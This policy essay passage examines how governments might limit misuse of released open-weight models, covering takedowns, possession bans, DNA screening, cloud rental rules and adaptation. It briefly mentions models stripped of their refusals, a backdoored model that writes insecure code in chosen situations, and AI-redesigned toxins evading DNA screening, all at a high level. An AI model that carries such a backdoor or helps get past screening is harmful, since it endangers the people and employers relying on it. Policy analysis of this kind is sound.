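10a Labs provides better evidence that convenience matters. It also counted new applications on GitHub built with language models stripped of their refusals, and found that the number rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, as a popular program made such models easy to install, and several months before the supply of new models of this kind jumped. This timing suggests that many developers use whatever takes the least effort, though it does not prove that easier installation caused the increase. Removing the easiest source should deter some of them.

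If a company runs a banned model for its customers, they do not have to find, download or install it. Wang and colleagues found two commercial services offering 3,930 of the image models in their study, including 1,517 drawn from the archive site. A takedown campaign that clears the download sites but leaves such services running will miss many of the casual users it is supposed to deter.

How much harm a takedown prevents depends on who would do the harm. Suppose 950 casual users and 50 determined ones would misuse a model, and a takedown stops 80% of the casual users but only 5% of the determined ones. If every user would do the same amount of harm, the takedown prevents about 76% of it. If each determined user would do 1,000 times as much harm as a casual one, it prevents only about 6%. These figures are invented, but the first case resembles sexual deepfakes, which schoolchildren can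 make with a simple app. The second is closer to biological weapons, where anyone capable of the laboratory work could also find a copy of the weights.

Takedowns might work better for the largest language models than these cases suggest. GPT-4chan had about six billion parameters, and many of Civitai's models were small add-on files that a volunteer could copy in the thousands. Far fewer volunteers could afford to host a model as large as GLM-5.2, and most of its users depend on commercial providers that would have to respond to a regulator. Takedowns would lose this advantage as people compressed the large models and as smaller models became equally capable.

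## Banning possession or use of a released model

A ban applies to the people who have or use a model, so it can in principle cover copies that can't be removed by takedowns, which apply to the websites and companies that offer the model. Legislators and officials have adopted or proposed four quite different kinds of ban.

| What the ban forbids | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing a model built for one crime | UK offence for tools made to create child sexual abuse images | Passed in April 2026, not in force in late August |
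| Using any model to do a particular harm | UK offence of creating fake intimate images of adults | In force since February 2026 |
| Using a model in government or business | Bans on DeepSeek on government devices | In force in several countries since early 2025 |
| Downloading a whole class of models | Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill on Chinese AI | Not passed |

Bans on abuse tools and fake intimate images inconvenience hardly any lawful users, whereas a download ban would affect a great many.

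### Possessing a model built for one crime

In the UK it was already illegal to make or possess child sexual abuse images, including AI-made ones, but legal to possess a model fine-tuned to produce them. Parliament closed that gap on paper with section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The section makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" to create such images or help create them, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service, so the offence covers model weights and the small add-on files that customise an image model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Matching sections apply to Scotland and Northern Ireland.

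The offence depends on what someone made the file for. An ordinary open image model may be able to produce abuse images, but its developer did not make it for that purpose, and people who download it for other reasons commit no offence. The Home Office's factsheet on the Act confirms that the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse, for example by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the results to other offenders. The IWF found one anonymous web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims.

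People have a defence if they did not know what the file was and had no reason to suspect, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for long. A hosting company is not liable if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out. Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai therefore have a strong reason to act on reports, but this offence gives them no reason to search for such files themselves.

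The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and the law firm Kingsley Napley expected it to take effect on 29 June (*Deepfakes to Deletion Orders*, 2026). Section 72 did not take effect then, because a minister must first set a start date, and none appears to have done so. The official text of the Act still marked the section as not in force on 25 August, so nobody could have been prosecuted for possessing such a model by then. The delay matters because the IWF found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

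Police can still use the older law on images. In 2024, a court in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for offences that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images.

Bans on possession can also obstruct safety work. The government acknowledged in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that developers could not lawfully test whether their own models would produce abuse images, because a test that produced one would itself have been a crime. The Act therefore lets ministers authorise organisations to do this testing and to possess the banned models for it. A ban on possessing models with dangerous hacking or biological abilities would need a similar but much wider exemption, because many more people study those models.

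### Making fake intimate images

Lawmakers can ban a harmful use without defining a forbidden model. Since 6 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to do so. The offence is the same whether the person used a commercial app or a private copy of an open model.

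Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating purported intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Possession alone is not an offence. A court asks whether a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. Defendants have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from creating images without consent. The Home Office published its police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only in October, so it is too early to judge the offence by the number of convictions.

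The European Union's ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It forbids companies to sell, put into service or use AI systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ban covers intimate images only if they are realistic and show an identifiable person, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Breaking it carries the AI Act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

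The ban took effect less than nine months after it was first proposed. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, and the Council, which represents the member states, first put it forward in March 2026. But by the time it took effect, people had been sharing models of real women on Civitai for about four years, since late 2022.

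*EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) summarised the provisional deal on the EU ban in May. The deal covered systems built to make such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures. For a hosted service, a reasonable measure might be a filter. A filter is much less convincing for open weights because the user can delete it, so a regulator might expect the developer to remove nude images from the training data instead. The ban could therefore change how developers train their next models. It can also reach companies that run "nudify" apps on top of existing models. It will do little about someone who runs an old model at home, because the AI Act's duties exclude personal use. National criminal law has to deal with that person, as the UK offence does.

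### Government and business use

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1, and its chatbot briefly became the most downloaded free app in the United States. Within weeks Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's apps and web services from their devices. Texas, New York State and Taiwan imposed similar bans. Officials worried mainly that the services would send sensitive data to China.

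Bans that cover government devices are the easiest to enforce, because the government owns the devices and decides what its employees may install. But these bans mostly concern DeepSeek's own services, not the model weights. A copy of R1 on an agency's own server sends nothing to China, and Microsoft was offering R1 on its cloud before the Australian order.

Employers have a separate reason to avoid the weights themselves. A developer could train a model to behave well in most situations but write insecure code in a few chosen ones, and the employer might never notice. A workplace ban removes that danger, but it doesn't stop criminals from using the same model against other people.

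### Downloading a class of models

Senator Hawley proposed a far broader ban in January 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China, which would probably have included downloading DeepSeek's weights. Anyone who wilfully violated the ban could have faced up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

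The bill defined the banned models by country of origin, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. It would have covered a small Chinese translation model but not a dangerous model released in France. Congress has not passed it.

The idea returned after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios reported on 20 July that officials in the Trump administration had revived a push against Chinese models, citing cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, they had earlier considered three measures:

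- putting Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist
- issuing an official warning against the use of Chinese models
- making American companies liable for security breaches that involve Chinese models they host

Officials had paused these plans because people inside the government objected to their effect on the market. This time, Axios's sources thought procurement rules, the threat of blacklisting and public pressure might persuade American companies to drop the models without an outright ban.

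The objections were partly about money. DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5, a more capable model. Coinbase's chief executive said using models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi had cut the company's AI spending nearly in half. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

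By the end of that week the White House was defending open weights, and officials were instead accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such conduct (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*). Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it almost certain that the administration would blacklist some Chinese companies.

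Axios wrote that adding a lab to the Entity List would effectively cut off unlicensed American access to its models. That seems too strong for open weights, since the list mainly restricts what people may supply to a listed company, and someone who downloads a file from a third party supplies nothing to that company. Moonshot released K3's weights on schedule, and no general ban on downloading or using Chinese models appears to have followed. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

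### Finding the file and defining its variants

Police usually find a model while looking for something else. At the British border, officers can scan a phone or laptop in about 15 seconds for abuse images already in a national database, and the 2026 Act lets them demand that a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains such images. According to the Home Office's factsheet, the scan detects only known material, so it would miss a newly generated image and presumably a model too. But a match can lead to an arrest, and a refusal to unlock can lead to seizure and a full examination of the disk, which is when officers are most likely to find a model.

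A ban can work for abuse models because their owners usually have illegal images as well. Someone who keeps a general-purpose model in breach of a download ban may have nothing else to attract suspicion. Tom's Hardware points out that a company can run the weights in a data centre with no internet connection. Regulators would then depend on inspections and informants. The government could order American sites to block downloads, but foreign sites and torrents would remain, as they do after a takedown.

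Officials would also have to decide which altered versions the ban covers. Suppose an American hospital fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on its own records, merges the result with an American model and compresses it. Officials could define the covered versions in three ways, each with a weakness.

A ban defined by descent would cover any model derived from the listed weights. Merged models and imitations would be hard to trace to those weights, and the ban would also cover variants that can no longer do anything dangerous.

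A ban defined **by ability** would cover any model that scores above a set level on a dangerous task. This definition comes closest to the actual risk, but somebody would have to test thousands of variants, and an ordinary owner could not be expected to know how a file on their computer scores.

A ban **by purpose** would cover models that someone adapted for a particular crime, as in the UK. Legislators could write a similar offence for models fine-tuned to help make biological weapons, which have hardly any lawful use outside a few vetted laboratories. But the original model, with only its refusals removed, might help an attacker nearly as much.

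### Whom a ban deters

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed a ban on Chinese open models in July 2026. He accepted that open weights may carry a higher risk of misuse, but argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would not reduce that risk, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This position went against Anthropic's immediate interest, since a ban would have removed cheaper rivals. Critics were unimpressed because he also supports mandatory testing and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) alleges in the rest of its headline that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

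Amodei is right about who would obey, but a business ban would also affect some criminals indirectly. Most people who use a model as large as GLM-5.2 depend on companies that host it. If those companies had to drop the model, a casual misuser would need to rent a server and set up the model alone. Programmers who maintain popular software for running models would probably stop supporting it too, and copies would become harder to use as hardware changed. Tom's Hardware similarly argues that restrictions on apps and payments still work on individuals, even though they can easily evade a technical block.

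Lawful users would lose the same conveniences. After closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its July break-in, the company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Uren reports that Hugging Face staff ran it on their own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the work would usually have taken days. They also avoided sending sensitive data to another company. A ban on Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 in its investigation.

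Some invented figures show how much depends on these two effects. Suppose a ban ends 95% of a model's lawful use, because lawful users obey, but only 5% of its misuse. The ban is then worthwhile only if misuse does more than

0.95 / 0.05 = 19

times as much harm as lawful use does good. If most misusers rely on commercial hosting, the ban might end 60% of misuse, and the harm would need to be only about 1.6 times the benefit. For a model built to make child abuse images, lawful use is close to zero, so even a ban that stops very little misuse is worth having.

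These calculations don't account for differences among misusers. Like a takedown, a business ban would mostly stop casual misusers, so it would be more useful against fraud and harassment than against a sophisticated attack.

### Encryption and printed guns

Governments have tried to restrict dangerous files before. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, which soon spread abroad. At the time, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and made it a crime to export it without a licence. Investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters printed PGP's source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

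The restrictions did affect mainstream products. For years American companies shipped web browsers abroad with deliberately weak encryption, so ordinary foreign customers had poor protection while anyone who cared enough could get PGP. The government largely abandoned the policy in 2000. A ban on open models could similarly deprive ordinary users while determined ones still got the models. But strong encryption mainly protects people, and the balance between protection and harm is less clear for a model that is good at hacking.

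In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published files for a plastic pistol that could be made with a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department demanded their removal, and copies remained on file-sharing sites. The Australian state of New South Wales later made it a crime to possess such files without authorisation, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. That law has an advantage over a ban on weights, because the owner has to turn the file into a gun to do any harm with it, and police can find a gun.

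### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a ban on publishing or downloading weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

The best precedents for treating model weights as protected speech come from the encryption disputes. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that source code was speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and struck down the export licensing rules. The court later withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code deserved protection.

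Weights fit this reasoning less well because a programmer can read source code, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. However, researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them, which resembles publishing data.

Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what AI may write. If he is right, a ban on weights might burden speech even if the weights themselves are only a tool. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper, though ink and paper are not speech.

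Even if weights are speech, the government could restrict them in some circumstances. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A narrow ban on models with a proven dangerous ability could rest on similar reasoning.

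A ban based on Chinese origin would be harder to defend. The Supreme Court upheld a law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025, but it relied on the app's collection of data about Americans. Model weights on a private server do not collect data for their developer. The court also ruled in 1965 that the post office could not require a written request before delivering communist propaganda from abroad to Americans.

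Possession at home has extra protection in the US. The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state could not punish someone merely for having obscene material in their own house. It later allowed bans on possessing abuse images of real children, but wholly synthetic images are a harder case. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a possession charge against a man accused of making such images with Stable Diffusion, but let the charges of producing and distributing them continue. The government appealed. A US version of the UK's section 72 could face the same objection if the model has never left its owner's computer.

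Requiring developers to get a licence before they publish raises the most serious difficulty, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance. Vagle argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights count as speech. The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any delay before that must be short and fixed, and the court must decide promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. The encryption rules failed in *Bernstein* partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not appeal to a court.

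If these safeguards were applied to weights, the law would name particular dangerous abilities and the tests for them, instead of referring broadly to national security. Officials might have 30 days to evaluate a model. The developer could then publish it unless the government had asked a judge for more time. The judge would need access to secret test results and to independent experts who could explain them.

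A 1979 case suggests that judges would take irreversibility seriously. The US government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge granted a temporary order, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favour could never be undone. Six months later a newspaper in Wisconsin published similar information, and the government dropped the case.

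## Controlling what a user needs besides the model

Nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from what that Wisconsin newspaper printed. Building one also takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely. Optimists about open models make a similar argument. A model gives its user only text, images or code, and doing harm usually takes something else as well, such as a piece of DNA, a powerful computer or a way to take payment. If someone controls access to that other thing, a government can still act years after the weights were published.

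Such a control works no matter which model, or which copy of it, the misuser has. A company that sells DNA doesn't need to know whether a customer got help from GLM-5.2, a stolen closed model or a textbook. But the control fails if misusers can do without the item, or if the supplier can't tell a harmful order from an ordinary one.

### Ordering DNA

A person who wants to make a virus from its published genetic sequence has to turn that sequence into physical DNA. Most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) calls this step a "choke point" for engineering proteins with AI.

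A careful DNA synthesis company uses software to compare each requested sequence with those of known toxins and dangerous microbes. If there is a close match, a member of staff asks what the customer wants the DNA for and can refuse to make it. This second check is necessary because vaccine researchers, among others, have good reasons to order some of these sequences.

Screening software that looks for close matches can miss a redesigned toxin, because two proteins can differ in many places and still do the same job. AI design tools are good at finding such alternatives. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann worked with the biochemist David Baker to redesign ricin, a poison from castor beans. Nearly all the redesigned sequences passed screening at four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

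For the study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used freely available design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, then ran them through four screening programs. The programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but did much worse on the variants. One missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news report on the study. After the researchers and the screening companies patched the software, it caught about 97%, on average, of the variants most likely to work. The researchers tested the designs on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

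The study is good evidence for the optimists. Nobody could have withdrawn the design tools, but the researchers could repair the screening. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that DNA companies around the world received the patch. But the work took ten months, and AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by only 4 to 7 months. If the lag in biology is similar and a closed model exposes the next weakness in screening, an open model could have the same ability before the patch is ready.

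The 97% figure also describes software, which protects people only if companies run it and act on the results. In a test made public in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and 36 sent them. Someone intending harm might also find a company that does not screen, pose as a legitimate researcher, or make the DNA themselves on a desktop machine.

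At the start of 2026, neither the United States, Britain nor the European Union had a general law obliging every DNA company to screen its orders:

- **United States.** A 2024 framework told scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.
- **Britain.** The government published guidance in October 2024, but companies may ignore it.
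- **European Union.** The Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, as part of a Biotech Act that still needed approval from the Parliament and the member states.

Many large companies screen voluntarily. Their trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has long put its members' share of the market at about 80%, but a misuser can order from the other 20%. The American approach has a similar gap, since a private buyer without a federal grant can order from any supplier. A law requiring every supplier to screen, including those that sell desktop machines, would close much of this gap. It would also help against people who use no AI, so legislators could pass it without first settling how dangerous open models are.

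### Renting a computer that can run the model

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. Moonshot published its 2.8 trillion parameters in a compressed form that takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Most of the parameters belong to groups called experts. The model uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, but it may need a different 16 for the next word fragment, so a server has to keep nearly all of the parameters in memory, according to the chipmaker AMD (2026). They fill about two thirds of the memory on eight of AMD's MI355X chips.

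vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular program for running models, recommends either those eight chips or eight of Nvidia's B300s. Most people would have to rent them. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on its own spare capacity at $64 an hour, or $10,752 a week, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Serving many customers at once takes far more hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to Northflank, another cloud company.

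A user who accepts worse answers can use less powerful hardware. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* offers a version compressed to 594 gigabytes, which runs on a high-end workstation. By Unsloth's measure, its accuracy is about 79%, compared with 90% for an 861-gigabyte version. K3 can even run very slowly on a laptop that reads parts of the model from disk as needed.

| Model | Size in gigabytes | What it takes to run | Who might notice misuse |
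|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as published | 1,560 | A server with eight of the newest data-centre chips | The cloud company that rents out the server |
| Kimi K3, heavily compressed | 594 | A high-end workstation | Nobody, once the user has bought the machine |
| GLM-5.3 at half a byte per parameter | 160 | One data-centre chip or a high-end workstation | The cloud company, or nobody |
| Small models | Under 32 | A gaming computer | Nobody |

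GLM-5.3 beat K3, the largest open model, on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench with about a ninth as many parameters. Controls on big servers would therefore miss some people using GLM-5.3, the more dangerous of the two. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that many other open models are small enough for a personal device.

### What cloud companies can check

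A company that rents out servers can ask who its customers are and see how many chips they use and for how long. It does not normally inspect what they run, and few businesses would trust it with their data if it did. A server running K3 for a hacker therefore looks much like one running K3 for a bank.

Companies that sell ready-made access to K3 could do more, because every request passes through their systems. They could filter and log requests, much as the developer of a closed model does. The attackers behind the LAMEHUG software used such a service to reach Alibaba's open model. A government could require these companies to monitor how customers use the most capable open models, and most lawful users would hardly notice. But someone determined to misuse a model would rent a server and run it there, or use a service in another country.

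Identity checks already appear in US export rules. Under a January 2026 rule, American companies can sell certain advanced chips to China only if, among other conditions, the buyer screens its own customers so that people on US restricted lists cannot use the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). This screening could catch a blacklisted company that rents chips under its own name, but probably not a criminal who uses a front company or a stolen identity.

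Checks on rented servers will also become less useful as models shrink. Suppose the checks stop half of the misusers who have to rent a server. They would stop 40% of all misusers if 80% had to rent, but only 5% if models of the same ability later ran on home computers and 10% still had to rent. Small models may catch up with larger ones within a year, so a government might have to introduce the checks quickly to get much benefit from them.

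### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The newest American rule on rented chips targets the companies that train models. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent them in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the release of K3 drew attention to this gap and that a US agency was mapping the rentals by August. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, also concluded that Chinese companies were using the cloud to get around chip controls.

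The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closed much of the gap on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it aimed to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

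"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across a single data centre or several linked ones. A chip's score is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. AMD lists the MI355X at 10,100 trillion operations per second on four-bit numbers, so eight of them score

8 × 10,100 × 4 ≈ 323,000

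The threshold is about 37 times that, so a Chinese company could rent about 37 servers, each able to run K3, from one data centre before the rule applied. A criminal based in London could rent any number, because the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not what it does.

Training a model like K3 takes far more chips than running it, so this is not a fault in the rule. The rule may delay K3's successors and so give people more time to prepare before the next dangerous ability reaches an open model. It can do very little about people who misuse K3 itself.

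### Export law and published weights

The same rule removed the only US export control written specifically for model weights. The Biden administration had created that control in January 2025, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and it applied only to certain advanced closed models. It exempted published weights. It also exempted the weights of closed models less capable than the best open model, since a foreign government would have no reason to steal a worse model than it could download. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally removed the control on weights 18 months later.

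Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that published weights were exempted from export controls partly for practical reasons. To comply with an export control, a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded the weights, which would end open access. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that even with these checks, people would evade the control, as they have evaded chip controls, and that it would do little about misuse inside the United States.

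Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only "at the right chokepoints". Advanced chips are the best chokepoint, because few companies make them and nobody can copy them like a file. Access to hosted models may be another. The June directive that made Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated such access as an export, although the law on this is unsettled.

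If the law allows it, the government might be able to forbid American cloud companies from running a dangerous open model for customers abroad. That would inconvenience foreign users who rely on those companies, but they could still use providers in other countries or their own machines. Chip controls would have a larger effect, though a slow one. Another Just Security article concludes that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed in the long run when developers worldwide share and adapt open models.

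### Web hosts, app stores and payment companies

The best evidence on commercial chokepoints comes from services that make fake sexual images. Many run on modified open models that nobody can recall, but a business selling these images also needs a web host, customers and a way to charge them. It usually gets these from large companies with reputations to protect. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 "nudify" websites and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or for delivering their pages. Those two companies could therefore have disrupted most of the sites, at least for a while.

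MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for deepfake pornography, seems to have closed because it lost a single supplier. When it shut down in May 2025, it posted a notice that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that data had been lost. In the same month, Civitai banned models of real people after payment companies had pressed for a ban.

Court action has been slower. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites that had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California. The other six remained available, and a closed site can reopen under a new name.

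Apple and Google are well placed to block harmful apps because they review apps before listing them, but they have let many through. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people. The companies removed many of them only after the group pointed them out. Both companies earn commissions on app sales, which gives them less reason to look hard for problems.

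A service that loses its suppliers can move to a small foreign host and accept cryptocurrency. It will probably lose many customers, since a schoolchild who can install an app may not know how to pay in bitcoin. But someone with a gaming computer and a downloaded image model doesn't need any of these suppliers.

Payment companies can also seriously harm lawful businesses. In July 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games, including legal ones. A shop usually can't appeal to a court before it loses its card payments. Governments should therefore define the forbidden service in law, as Britain did with its offence of supplying intimate image generators, instead of leaving payment companies to decide which legal content to reject.

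### Which harms have a chokepoint

This kind of control works best for biological weapons, because nearly everyone who wants to build a virus from its sequence needs synthetic DNA, and a supplier can examine an order before sending it. Chemical weapons are similar, because many of the ingredients are already under international control. Waiting for evidence is most dangerous for these two kinds of harm, so governments should strengthen the controls whatever they decide about open models. The controls on DNA will weaken if desktop DNA synthesis machines improve and their makers do not build in screening.

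Controls of this kind work only partly against sexual deepfakes. Hosts, app stores and payment companies can put the easy-to-use commercial services, which supply many of the casual users, out of business. These companies can't stop a person who makes the images at home and shares them privately.

Hardly anything a hacker needs before an attack can be controlled. The attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a target with a flaw, and the best open model for the job fits on one workstation. If the motive is money, some control is possible afterwards, because a fraudster needs a bank account to receive the payment and a ransomware gang has to turn cryptocurrency into something it can spend. Banks and exchanges can freeze the proceeds and sometimes identify the criminal. A group that wants to spy on a ministry or shut down a power station has no proceeds to freeze, so the target's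 own defences, such as prompt software patching, matter much more.

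## Strengthening defences instead of recalling models

When a hospital fixes a software flaw, it becomes safer from everyone who might have exploited it, whether they have GLM-5.3, a stolen closed model or no AI at all. Much of the optimists' case depends on this kind of protection. If society can become less vulnerable as quickly as open models improve, it matters much less that nobody can recall them. In 2026 cybersecurity defenders had to try to do this quickly, and they did better than many had feared, but biological defences take much longer to build.

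### What adaptation means

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI, taking as given what the models can do and who has them. Once a model's weights are public, a government has to take both as given. They describe harm as a chain of five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three.

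Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal secret designs. The company can hide its employees' contact details to make the attack harder to attempt, a strategy Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can defend itself by training staff to spot such emails and by letting very few people open the designs. It can also prepare a remedy, such as planting false documents among the real ones so that a buyer cannot trust what the thief sells. DNA screening is a form of avoidance because it denies an attacker something the attack requires.

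Adapting well takes a repeated cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues admit that this can be slow, and that some harm may become permanent before the cycle is complete. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the danger. Backup generators and compensation can limit the damage from an attack on a power grid, but little can remedy deaths from a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptation alongside controls on models, including staged release, which gives everyone else more time to adapt.

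### Using the time before an ability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner expects controls on access to fail eventually because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast. Training the most advanced models is increasingly expensive, so a government can watch the few companies able to do it. But to keep terrorists from getting a model that could help a novice hack a power grid, it would at first have to watch a few huge data centres, and a few years later anyone with a good gaming computer. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

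Toner would use the preparation time, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen defences. Governments could help critical infrastructure operators rework their security, and encourage companies to build the newest AI abilities into defensive software before attackers have them. Governments could also defend against biological attacks by stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and paying for vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses.

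Toner counts the time available to prepare from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasting therefore lengthens that time, as does temporarily delaying open releases, which she supports. She accepts that her plan could fail if the time is too short, infrastructure operators are too slow, or someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking.

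Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They point out that restricting access depends on a single barrier, which one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could destroy. Resilience, their word for society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, spreads defences across many organisations.

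Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from earlier hacking tools. For years, programs called fuzzers have fed software unusual input to make it crash, finding flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download fuzzers for free, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet was much less secure, and that fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved.

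The weakest part of Kapoor and Narayanan's plan is its reliance on coordination, which they themselves think the US federal government is bad at organising. Resilience needs legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and small utilities to act on what they are told. A plan that depends on better government is not obviously more realistic than asking a few developers to wait, though the two are compatible.

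### The head start from Mythos Preview

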